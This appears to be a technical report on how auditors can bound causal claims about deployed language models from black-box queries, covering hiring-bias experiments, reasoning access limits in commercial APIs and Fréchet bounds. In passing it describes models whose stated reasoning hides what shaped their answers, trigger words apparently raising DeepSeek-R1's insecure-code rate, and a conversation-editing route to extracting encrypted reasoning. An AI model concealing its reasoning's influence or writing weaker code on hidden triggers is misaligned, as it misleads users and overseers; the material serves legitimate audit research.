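# Bounding causal claims about deployed AI models from black-box access

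## Audits, access and causal claims

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a claim or a standard. Many important claims are causal, such as the claim that an applicant's race makes no difference to a hiring model's decision, or that a certain phrase in a prompt makes a coding model write less secure code. An auditor who can only send text to a model and read its output can settle some causal claims, but for others can only narrow the answer to a range of values. Partial identification is the branch of statistics for working out how narrow that range can be, given the data and stated assumptions. Economists developed most of it, and its published uses in AI auditing mostly concern fairness.

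Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation. An external auditor is independent but hired by the organisation. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit, has no such contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also count independent assessors as third parties when a company gives them access to its confidential records. They add that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

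### Three claims about deployed models

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that anti-discrimination law covers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether one such attribute, race, affects hiring decisions. They gave fourteen models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and one of white Americans, and the models answered yes or no to offering each candidate a phone screen. Over 24,024 pairs per model, the gap in yes rates ranged from 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-coded names (GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023) to 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

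Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may want to know whether the answer depends on that text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a way to test this directly by planting a hint at the start of the model's reasoning, leaving the user's query unchanged, and checking whether something that normally appears in the answer goes missing.

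A trigger is an input feature that switches a model into behaviour it does not otherwise show. The security firm CrowdStrike looked for something close to this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare objected that this figure comes from one very specific scenario, which may be cherry-picked. The objection has some force, since TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations of trigger words.

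### Four kinds of access

How well an auditor can support causal claims about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the categories of access that much later work follows. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access is full access to the weights, the numbers learned in training; the activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer; and the gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, logs, source code and the staff who built the model. An auditor can have it with or without any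 of the other three.

Papers use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployment's logs and system prompts but none of the model's internals, almost the reverse of Casper's usage. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues keep Casper's three levels of model access and pair each with an amount of background information, to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. They find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for an audit; Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum.

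### What makes a claim causal

A causal claim compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. For one job application, let Y(1) be the model's decision if the applicant's name is white-coded and Y(0) its decision if the name is Black-coded. Each decision is coded as 1 for a callback and 0 for no callback. The effect of the name on that application is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average of this effect over many applications, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the average treatment effect.

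That average is one possible estimand, the exact quantity an audit claim is about. Auditors need to define the estimand carefully for a language model because the model usually picks its words partly at random. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the outcome is therefore a random variable whose distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings (the rules for turning token probabilities into text). This means that changing the decoding settings also changes the estimand.

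Observing a system answers a different question from intervening on it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must use historical data when enough of it exists. The auditor can compute each group's callback rate from past decisions. But the groups may also differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for, so a gap in rates combines the effects of those differences with any effect of race on the tool's decisions. The raw gap may well be the right estimand for a law about disparate impact, but it is not the average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

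An auditor who writes the prompts is in a better position, because they decide which name goes on which profile. The two sets of prompts then differ only in the names, which makes the audit an experiment. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) developed this approach in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* for outsiders trying to detect websites' use of visitors' data. They proved that information flows from an input to an output exactly when the input can have a causal effect on the output with the other inputs held fixed. They also proved that no method can guarantee correct detection for an analyst in that position, so they turned to statistical experiments. The same design works for commercial models. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), for example, describes sending polite and impolite versions of the same prompt to GPT-4-Turbo and comparing the length of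 the replies.

So black-box access supports some causal claims without any theory of what goes on inside the model. The average effect of the name across the profiles that Gao and colleagues sent is point-identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would fix it to a single value. This requires that one query not influence the next, that the same model answer throughout, and that the edit amount to one definite change. *Compared to What?* (2026) doubts that the last condition holds for attributes that a prompt can express in many wordings.

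An auditor can give a model both versions of a prompt, whereas a patient in a drug trial either takes the drug or does not. Gao and colleagues also switched off the randomness in the replies, so each pair shows both potential outcomes for the same profile. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs (5.8%), favouring the white-coded name in 953 and the other name in 443. Dividing the difference between those two counts by the total number of pairs gives the 2.12-point gap.

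### Two kinds of uncertainty

Any real audit sends a finite number of queries, so its estimates have a margin of error. If CrowdStrike ran each of its 50 coding tasks five times per configuration, as TechRadar describes, the Tibet figure rests on 250 replies, and the usual margin of error is between five and six percentage points either way. More runs would shrink that margin, but repeating the same 121 configurations would not show how the model responds under an untested one.

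*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction between sampling error and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Sampling error comes from having too few observations and vanishes as they accumulate, but an identification problem would remain even if the auditor had infinitely many. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), only a different and better type of data will help with an identification problem.

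Charles Manski's standard example is missing data, and refusals make it a natural one for language models. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model screens applications. It refuses to answer 10% of queries, and when it does answer, it says "approve" 60% of the time. What would its approval rate be if it always answered? The overall rate is a weighted sum:

P(approve) = P(approve | answers) × P(answers) + P(approve | refuses) × P(refuses)

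= 0.60 × 0.90 + *q* × 0.10

The unknown *q* is the share of refused queries that the model would have approved. The audit data don't constrain *q*, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The approval rate is therefore between 54% (if *q* is 0) and 64% (if *q* is 1). These two rates are the bounds, the lowest and highest values of the estimand compatible with the data and the assumptions.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds always equals the share of missing answers, here ten percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the sampling error in each bound from about three points to about 0.3, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

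The interval is also sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow it without another kind of data or a further assumption, because every value inside it fits everything the auditor could ever observe. "Between 50% and 70%" would also be true, but wider than necessary. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states that the bounds collapse to a point when nothing is missing and cover the whole possible range when everything is missing.

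Whether refusals create an identification problem depends on the estimand. If the claim concerns the share of submitted applications that end in approval, a refusal counts as a non-approval, and the answer is 54%. The ten points of uncertainty arise only if the claim concerns what the model would have done had it answered.

### Buying precision with assumptions

An auditor who wants a single number can make the missing-at-random assumption, that the refused queries resemble the answered ones. This sets *q* to 0.60, and the approval rate becomes exactly 60%. A weaker assumption, that the model would approve refused queries at no higher a rate than the others, gives 54% to 60%. The query results are the same whichever assumption the auditor makes, so the added precision comes entirely from the assumption. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less believable as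 the assumptions behind it get stronger. Molinari notes that the data at hand cannot refute the missing-at-random assumption, which is a concern because the conclusion depends on it.

Auditors routinely make the assumption, often without stating it, by deleting refusals before they compute anything. Gao and colleagues dropped replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no", which does no harm if such replies are very rare or unrelated to the name. In other settings, refusals clearly depend on the group. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to a person with a given nationality and mental health history. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American, while the other two models never refused. Without assumptions about how Llama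 would have answered when it refused, the bounds on the share of its answers with any given yes-or-no property would be 72 percentage points wide for North Koreans and 33 for Americans.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had several tools guess the race of North Carolina voters from their names and checked the guesses against the voters' own reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for 50.5% of voters. It was right for 89.3% of those it labelled, but only 45.1% of all voters. If it had labelled everyone, its accuracy would have been between 45.1% and 94.6%.

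If the missing labels were missing at random, Haiku's overall accuracy would be 89.3%, but the evidence is against that assumption. A conventional classifier called pyethnicity scored 90.0% on the voters Haiku labelled and 78.5% overall, which implies about 67% on those Haiku left out, so Haiku had labelled the easy cases. In a small pilot, Pipal and colleagues also found that every rewording of the instruction that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the labelled names. If Haiku would instead have matched pyethnicity on the voters it left out, its overall accuracy would be about 78%, eleven points below the missing-at-random figure from the same data.

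Assumption-free bounds can be too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys in 1953 and gave them up for that reason, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts. The bounds for Haiku do seem too wide. Whether the screening model's bounds are too wide depends on the question. Its interval of 54% to 64% is enough to show that the model would approve a majority, without any assumption about the refusals.

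Causal questions can be treated the same way, because a counterfactual is a missing outcome. As an invented example, suppose half the applicants in the historical hiring data had white-coded names, and the tool advanced 50% of them and 40% of the others. Nobody observed the decision each applicant would have received under the other kind of name. If we assume the worst and best cases for those missing decisions, the average effect of a white-coded name on the rate of advancement lies between −45 and +55 percentage points. With yes-or-no outcomes and no further assumptions, such an interval is always 100 points wide and always contains zero, however many years of records the auditor has. An auditor who can set the name can obtain the missing outcomes by querying the tool with the other kind of name.

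### What to ask of each claim

For each of the three claims, an auditor can ask what unlimited queries would determine exactly, what they would only bound, and what they would leave unconstrained.

In an audit for race, an experiment identifies the average gap in decisions for the profiles, names and settings tested. If replies are random, it only bounds the number of flips, the cases in which the decision would differ between the two versions, because a small gap could come from a few flips that mostly go one way or from many that nearly cancel. The experiment does not establish the effect on real applicants, whose documents and employers' instructions the auditor has not seen.

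Causal claims about a model's stated reasoning are harder to establish. If the interface lets the auditor write part of the reasoning, the effect of the inserted text is point-identified. How much of a prompt's effect passes through the reasoning the model writes itself is a different quantity, which the auditor can only bound unless they make stronger assumptions. If the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, the auditor cannot see the text that the claim is about.

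An auditor can determine the effect of each trigger phrase tested. If the tested inputs cover a known share of a wider set, the auditor can also bound how often the behaviour would appear across that set, but cannot tell whether an untested phrase would trigger it.

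## What commercial interfaces let an auditor change and observe

Outside auditors usually access a commercial model through its API (application programming interface), which developers' software uses to send the model requests. The provider decides which settings a request can include and what comes back with the answer, which limits the experiments an auditor can run. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, tightened these limits during 2026, mainly by restricting what developers can do with a model's reasoning. Consumer apps built on the same models can behave differently from the API.

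### Prompts and repeated queries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let a developer write the prompt and send it many times, which is enough for an experiment with paired names. OpenAI also lets developers supply the earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's own replies. An auditor can therefore invent a past reply and measure how it affects the next one.

Query fees rarely prevent an audit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with batched requests at half price. If an auditor repeated Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, which had 24,024 pairs of candidates, using two queries per pair with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens each, it would cost about $1,440, or $720 in batches.

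The experiment also requires that one query not influence the next. OpenAI describes text-generation requests as independent of each other unless the developer links them. Anthropic's API has an optional feature that can break this condition. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, on several Claude models, safety classifiers can decline a request, and a developer can have the API pass declined requests to another Claude model. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. An auditor who repeats a prompt with this feature on could get answers from two models.

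With the feature off, a declined request comes back marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. The auditor can then count exactly how many outcomes the classifiers removed, and the bounds for missing answers require that count. An audit of insecure code could lose many outcomes this way, because harmless security work can also trigger the classifier for cyberattacks.

### Randomness and token probabilities

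Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest one, so an auditor can compare versions of a prompt using one reply to each. Many current models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists fourteen Claude models that reject any temperature other than the default, and the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the setting on every model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from requests unless they have switched reasoning off. In mid-2025, Microsoft already listed temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted.

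An auditor can still estimate average effects at the default temperature by repeating each prompt. In one respect this is a better estimand, because it describes the settings that other customers of the same API get. However, the auditor can no longer directly observe the effect in an individual case. If one version of a profile gets a yes and the other gets a no, the difference may be due to the name or to chance.

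A fixed random seed would let the auditor give both versions the same random numbers, but neither *Thinking* nor *Using GPT-6* mentions a seed setting.

Token probabilities let an auditor measure the average with fewer queries. Suppose a model without reasoning would say yes to one version of a profile 60% of the time and to the other 61% of the time. An auditor who can read the probability of "yes" needs one query per version. An auditor who can only count replies needs about 18,000 per version to measure the gap to within one percentage point. Not having the probabilities adds only sampling error here, so the auditor can make up for it with more queries.

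Token probabilities are less useful with a reasoning model. The model answers after writing its reasoning, so the probability of "yes" at that point applies only to that particular piece of reasoning, and the auditor would still have to average over many replies. OpenAI supports token probabilities on its GPT-6 models only with reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An audit of those two models through the public API is therefore black-box.

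### Reading the reasoning

None of the three providers returns the raw reasoning of its current models. Anthropic states that no display setting reveals it. Developers can request a summary, written by a different model, but it is hidden by default on newer Claude models. OpenAI provides summaries to developers who opt in, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic was already returning summaries for its Claude 4 models in mid-2025.

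When an interface shows only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, an auditor can measure how changing an applicant's name alters the summary, but not how it alters the reasoning. The summary depends on both the audited model and the model that summarises its reasoning. If the reasoning mentions the applicant's race and the summariser leaves it out, the auditor won't see that mention. A difference between two summaries may also come from the summariser's wording rather than a difference in the reasoning.

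The length of the reasoning is easier to observe, because OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response and Google reports a similar count. An auditor can therefore point-identify the effect of a name on how long the model reasons, even without being able to read the reasoning. A large effect would suggest that the model handles the two versions differently, but it wouldn't explain why.

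An auditor might try to get around the restriction by telling the model to write out its reasoning in the reply. Anthropic warns that its classifiers can decline such requests, and it charges for the ones they decline. Many older test prompts include a scratchpad for the model to fill in before answering or a "reasoning" field in a structured reply, and either may trigger a refusal. A developer can still ask for a short explanation of the answer, but that explanation is separate from the reasoning that preceded the answer.

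### Changing the reasoning

An auditor can read a model's reasoning, but needs to change it to learn how it affects the answer. The most direct method is prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's output, including its reasoning, and the model continues from there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, for example, uses prefilling to plant hints.

Anthropic rejects prefilled replies on Claude 4.6 and every later model. Earlier models accept them only with reasoning off. Developers also cannot edit reasoning that a Claude model has already produced, because the API returns the full text in encrypted form and checks that developers send it back unchanged. OpenAI also keeps reasoning in encrypted items, and Google instructs developers to resend its encrypted blocks exactly as they received them.

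Some other companies return the text of the model's reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), returns it as an ordinary field that the developer sends back with the next request. If the developer omits the field, the model continues without its earlier reasoning, so an auditor can measure how that reasoning affects later turns. Xiaomi also returns the text, but its *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* warns that omitting the reasoning causes an error in conversations where the model has used tools.

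If encryption were the only restriction on a model's reasoning, an auditor could still run one useful experiment without reading it. Suppose a Claude model reads a job application, reasons about it and then asks to look something up. The auditor returns the search result and also changes the name on the application. The model then continues with a prompt that contains the new name and the reasoning it wrote for the original one. Comparing its decision with the decision in an unedited run gives a rough measure of the direct effect, the part of the name's effect that remains when the reasoning stays the same. The measure is rough because the model may reason again before deciding.

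Anthropic has now blocked this method on its newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API checks whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and all the messages before a block of reasoning are the same as when the model wrote it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer chooses to have the affected blocks removed. The model then answers without the reasoning the auditor wanted to hold fixed.

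The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. An auditor with an older account may therefore be able to run an experiment on Opus 5.5 that one with a newer account can't replicate.

OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. If a developer inserts or edits content before a piece of reasoning, the API removes that reasoning. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes this rule, but an earlier version from June 2026 does not. Deleting a whole earlier message does not by itself trigger the removal, so an auditor could put the applicant's name in its own message, let the model reason, and then delete that message. This would compare a name with no name, not one name with another.

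### Switching reasoning off

An auditor can measure the overall effect of letting a model reason by comparing its answers with reasoning turned on and off, but this doesn't show whether an answer depends on the content of the reasoning. Many of the most capable models no longer allow the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to turn reasoning off, though some smaller models still accept them.

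When a model's reasoning can't be turned off, an auditor can usually still change how much the model reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI call this setting "effort", and Google calls it "thinking level". Because the auditor chooses the setting, the setting's average effect on the answers is point-identified. But comparing low and high effort doesn't show how the model would answer without reasoning.

In its adaptive reasoning setting, Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests. The requests it reasons about are probably harder, so comparing replies with and without reasoning would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of difficulty.

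### Knowing which model answered

An audit result applies to the model that produced it, and providers update their models. OpenAI used to offer dated versions that a developer could hold fixed, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. It lists only one version of GPT-6 Astra, the undated "gpt-6-astra". If the company changed the model behind that name, the name in the auditor's records would stay the same. Anthropic reports which model wrote each reply. This reveals a switch between models but can't prove that the weights behind a name are unchanged.

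Auditors can limit the bias from an unannounced model update by sending both versions of each prompt close together in random order. The update would then affect the responses to both versions about equally, so the comparison would remain fair. However, the measured difference would be an average over two models, and the auditor might not know it.

### Permitted operations in late 2026

The table covers the public APIs as the providers documented them on the dates shown. "Not covered" means the provider's pages discussed here do not address the operation, which may still be available. The last column assumes the auditor runs the model on their own hardware.

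| Operation | Anthropic (Nov.–Dec. 2026) | OpenAI (Oct.–Nov. 2026) | Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, Sept. 2026) | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the prompt and repeat it | Yes, but classifiers may decline it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set temperature | No on current models | Only with reasoning off | Not covered | Yes |
| Fix the random seed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
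| Read token probabilities | Not covered | Only with reasoning off | Not covered | Yes |
| Read raw reasoning | No; summary on request | No; summary on request | No; summary on request | Yes |
| Prefill the reply | No from Claude 4.6 onwards | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| Write or edit the reasoning | No | No | No; developers must resend it unmodified | Yes |
| Edit the prompt but keep the reasoning | No on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; older accounts only on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No from GPT-6.2 onwards, though deleting whole messages may work | Not covered | Yes |
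| Switch reasoning off | No on Opus 5.5, Fable and Mythos; partly on Sonnet 5.5; yes on Haiku 5.5 except at the highest effort levels | No on GPT-6 Astra, 6.1 Sol, 6.2 Astra and 6.2 Sol; yes on GPT-6 Sol, 6 Luna and 6.1 Terra | No "off" level for Gemini 3.8 Flash; the lowest is "low" | Yes |
| Know which version answered | Reply names the model | Undated name for GPT-6 Astra; dated versions for GPT-5.5 and some earlier models | Not covered | Yes |

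### The providers' reasons and the cost to auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI say they restrict edits mainly to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to extract its models' abilities. A user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. A model trained on that text might gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI likewise presents removing reasoning items as a safeguard against distillation.

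Preventing distillation is a serious reason for these limits, but also a commercial one, since the same rules protect the companies from competitors. It applies most clearly to the limits on raw reasoning and edits around it. It explains the limits on temperature less well, and *Thinking* and *Using GPT-6* give no reason for those.

Auditors' experiments look just like abuse, because someone testing whether a model discriminates and someone copying it may both edit a conversation and keep the model's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, but the help it offers is for developers who need to adjust their software, and it makes no exemption for auditors or researchers. A provider can still give chosen evaluators deeper access by private agreement.

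In 2024, an auditor could ask a Claude model to reason step by step in its reply, read all the reasoning, rewrite one step and let the model finish. An auditor can still run this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because they accept prefilled replies with reasoning off. An auditor can also run every experiment in the table on an open-weight model. Applying either set of results to Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra means assuming that the newer model behaves the same way, which an auditor can't test directly through its public API.

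## Computing bounds from query results

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications. An auditor draws applications at random from one pool and sends 1,000 under name A and 1,000 under name B. The model approves 62% of the first set (p1 = 0.62) and 55% of the second (p0 = 0.55).

Applying the methods below to a language model's loan decisions is part of the illustration, and so are all the numbers about this model.

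### The average effect

The average effect of using name A instead of name B is p1 − p0 = 0.07, or seven percentage points. The experiment point-identifies it. (Whether a name stands for race is a separate question.) Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.03 to 0.11. Four times as many queries would halve the width of that interval.

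### How many decisions would flip

The same two rates, seven points apart, could arise if name A helps in 7% of cases and never hurts, or if it helps in 45% of cases and hurts in 38%.

A run is one application combined with one draw of the model's random numbers. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, an auditor working at the default temperature sees each run under only one name, because each query uses new random numbers.

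Every run belongs to one of four response types. The last two columns show the mixtures of these types with the fewest and the most flips that produce both approval rates, 0.62 and 0.55.

| Response type | Under name A | Under name B | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Approve | Approve | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| A only | Approve | Reject | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| B only | Reject | Approve | 0.00 | 0.38 |
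| Never | Reject | Reject | 0.38 | 0.00 |

To derive these extremes, let *a* be the share of runs that end in approval under both names. The "A only" share is then p1 − *a* and the "B only" share is p0 − *a*, so the share of flips is p1 + p0 − 2*a*. The value of *a* can't exceed the smaller approval rate, 0.55. It also can't fall below p1 + p0 − 1 = 0.17, because the "never" share would then be negative. Substituting the two limits gives

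|p1 − p0| ≤ share of flips ≤ min(p1 + p0, 2 − p1 − p0)

which is 0.07 to 0.83 here. These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They are sharp, since each extreme mixture in the table reproduces both observed rates exactly. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) notes that this simple recipe works for yes-or-no outcomes but not in general, so an auditor who collects credit scores instead of approvals needs a different formula.

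The problem is familiar to companies that test changes to their websites. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a test in which half of the users shown each version click. The change may affect nobody, or it may cause half the users to click and stop the other half from clicking.

### What the rates imply about one applicant

A person who has just received a decision may ask whether the name was responsible for it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome which did occur would not have occurred without the supposed cause. In the loan example, it is the chance that an approval under name A would have been a rejection under name B. To calculate it, the auditor divides the "A only" share by the approval rate under name A:

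max(0, p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1

The lower bound is 0.07 / 0.62, or about 0.11, and the upper bound is 0.45 / 0.62, or about 0.73.

A complaint is more likely to come from someone the model rejected under name B. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency applies to that case. Its bounds have the same numerators, but the denominator is the rejection rate under name B, 0.45, so the bounds are 0.16 and 1.00. The name may therefore account for anywhere from about one in six of those rejections to all of them.

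Tian and Pearl connect these bounds to a rule of thumb courts have often used, that a defendant is responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. More than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, which meets the "more probable than not" standard. But the probability of necessity can also exceed one half when the risk doesn't double. For example, name B raises the risk of rejection only from 0.38 to 0.45, a ratio of 1.18, yet the bounds still allow the name to be responsible for every rejection under name B.

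### Repeating each application

An auditor can narrow these bounds with the same access by sending each application many times under each name and estimating its approval rate under each. Suppose half the applications are for business loans, with approval rates of 0.90 under name A and 0.50 under name B, and half are for personal loans, with rates of 0.34 under A and 0.60 under B. The overall rates are still 0.62 under A and 0.55 under B.

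Applying the Fréchet formula to each half gives bounds of 0.40 to 0.60 for business loans and 0.26 to 0.94 for personal loans. Averaging these gives overall bounds of 0.33 to 0.77, so the name changes at least 33% of decisions. The average effect is only seven percentage points because the effects in the two halves run in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

Kallus proved that bounds averaged over groups in this way remain sharp. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) has a related result for studies without random assignment. In those studies, summing the groups' endpoints also gives sharp bounds if the overall rates are known from elsewhere.

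The improvement for an individual can be much larger. For someone rejected for a business loan under name B, the chance that they would have been approved under name A is at least (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. From the overall rates alone, the auditor could conclude only that this chance is at least 0.16.

For a single application, the width of the flip bounds is twice the smallest of its approval and rejection rates under the two names. If the model always gives the same decision under one of the names, the width is zero and the flips are point-identified. Repetition therefore helps most when the model is nearly deterministic on each application but its decisions vary across applications. It doesn't help if every application has the same two approval rates.

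Repetition also needs enough queries, because too few will inflate the lower bound. Suppose an application has an approval rate of 0.50 under both names, so its true lower bound is zero. With five queries per name, the two observed rates would differ by about 0.25 on average, just by chance. With 100 queries per name, the average difference would still be about 0.06. Because the bound uses absolute differences, all of this noise would look like flips. Testing 50 applications 100 times under each name takes 10,000 queries, which would cost about $300 at the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier. An auditor with less money could predict each application's rates from its contents. Kallus provides an estimation method for this, designed so that poor predictions usually leave the bounds valid but wider than necessary.

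If an auditor sends each application once under each name and treats the share of pairs with different decisions as the share of flips, the auditor is assuming that, for a given application, the decisions under the two names are statistically independent. In the loan example, about 52% of these pairs would differ, but about 49% would differ even if the auditor sent each application twice under name B.

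### Sharing a random seed

An auditor who runs an open-weight model can use the same random seed for both names in each run, then count the runs in which the two decisions differ. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same idea to work out how an existing text would have read if an altered model had generated it.

Shared randomness also helps estimate averages. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used it to compare models on standard tests and needed up to 75% fewer samples than with independent sampling to reach the same conclusions. Sharing randomness changes which outputs are paired but not how often each model produces each output, so the average difference stays the same. In the loan example, if the answer were a single token and every application had the same two rates,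 a shared seed could cut the margin of error on the seven-point gap from 4.3 points to 1.6.

The number of flips is more problematic, because it depends on the sampler, the procedure that turns token probabilities and random numbers into a choice. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that many samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual outputs. They tested two:

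- Inverse transform sampling lines up the tokens in a fixed order and gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. It draws one random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it.
- Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each token from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

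To see how much the choice can matter, suppose the loan model can also refer an application to a human. Under name A, it approves, rejects and refers with probabilities 0.62, 0.10 and 0.28, respectively. Under name B, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. A flip is a run in which the model would approve the application under exactly one of the two names.

| Sampler | Share of flips with a shared seed |
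|---|---|
| Inverse transform, in the order approve, reject, refer | 0.07 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.21 |
| Inverse transform, in the order reject, approve, refer | 0.43 |

Someone who saw only the model's ordinary replies could not tell these samplers apart. Even reordering the vocabulary changes the share of flips from 7% to 43%.

When the model has only two possible one-token answers, Gumbel-max sampling always gives the lower Fréchet bound for each application, so the single number it produces is as low as the data allow. This follows from a property called counterfactual stability. If the model chose "approve", and changing the name raises the probability of approval relative to that of rejection, then the model would not have chosen "reject" under the new name. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that Gumbel-max has this property and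 that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the property rules out flips in one of the two directions.

Haugh and Singal (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that counterfactual stability needs justification in each application, and that Gumbel-max is only one of the mechanisms that satisfy it. In their example, a court wants to know whether a woman who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had paid for her scans. They calculate the lowest and highest answers over all the mechanisms that fit the data, rather than choosing one.

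Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampler that is a known piece of software. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, is a Gumbel-max sampler. If a lender uses it, a shared-seed count correctly describes what the lender's system would have done with the same random numbers. But the lender could switch samplers without changing any applicant's chance of approval, and it would be odd if the switch made the lender more or less discriminatory. The bounds hold for every sampler, so an auditor should report them next to any shared-seed count and name the sampler.

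The same caution applies to Chatzi and colleagues' bias test. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records and kept 114 fictional people, among whom men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Changing sex therefore affected individual incomes even though the original medians were equal, but the size of the effect may be specific to the Gumbel-max sampler.

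### Linear programming over response types

The Fréchet formula covers two names and two possible decisions. For more complicated audits, a computer can do what the table of response types did by hand. The auditor lists every response type, treats their shares as unknowns and writes down what the data require:

always + A only = 0.62

always + B only = 0.55

always + A only + B only + never = 1

with no share below zero. The computer then finds the smallest and largest values of "A only + B only" that satisfy these conditions. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the conditions are all weighted sums. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced the approach to causal inference in the 1990s, and Tian and Pearl used Balke's software to derive their formulas. The resulting bounds are sharp because the search covers every possible mixture of types.

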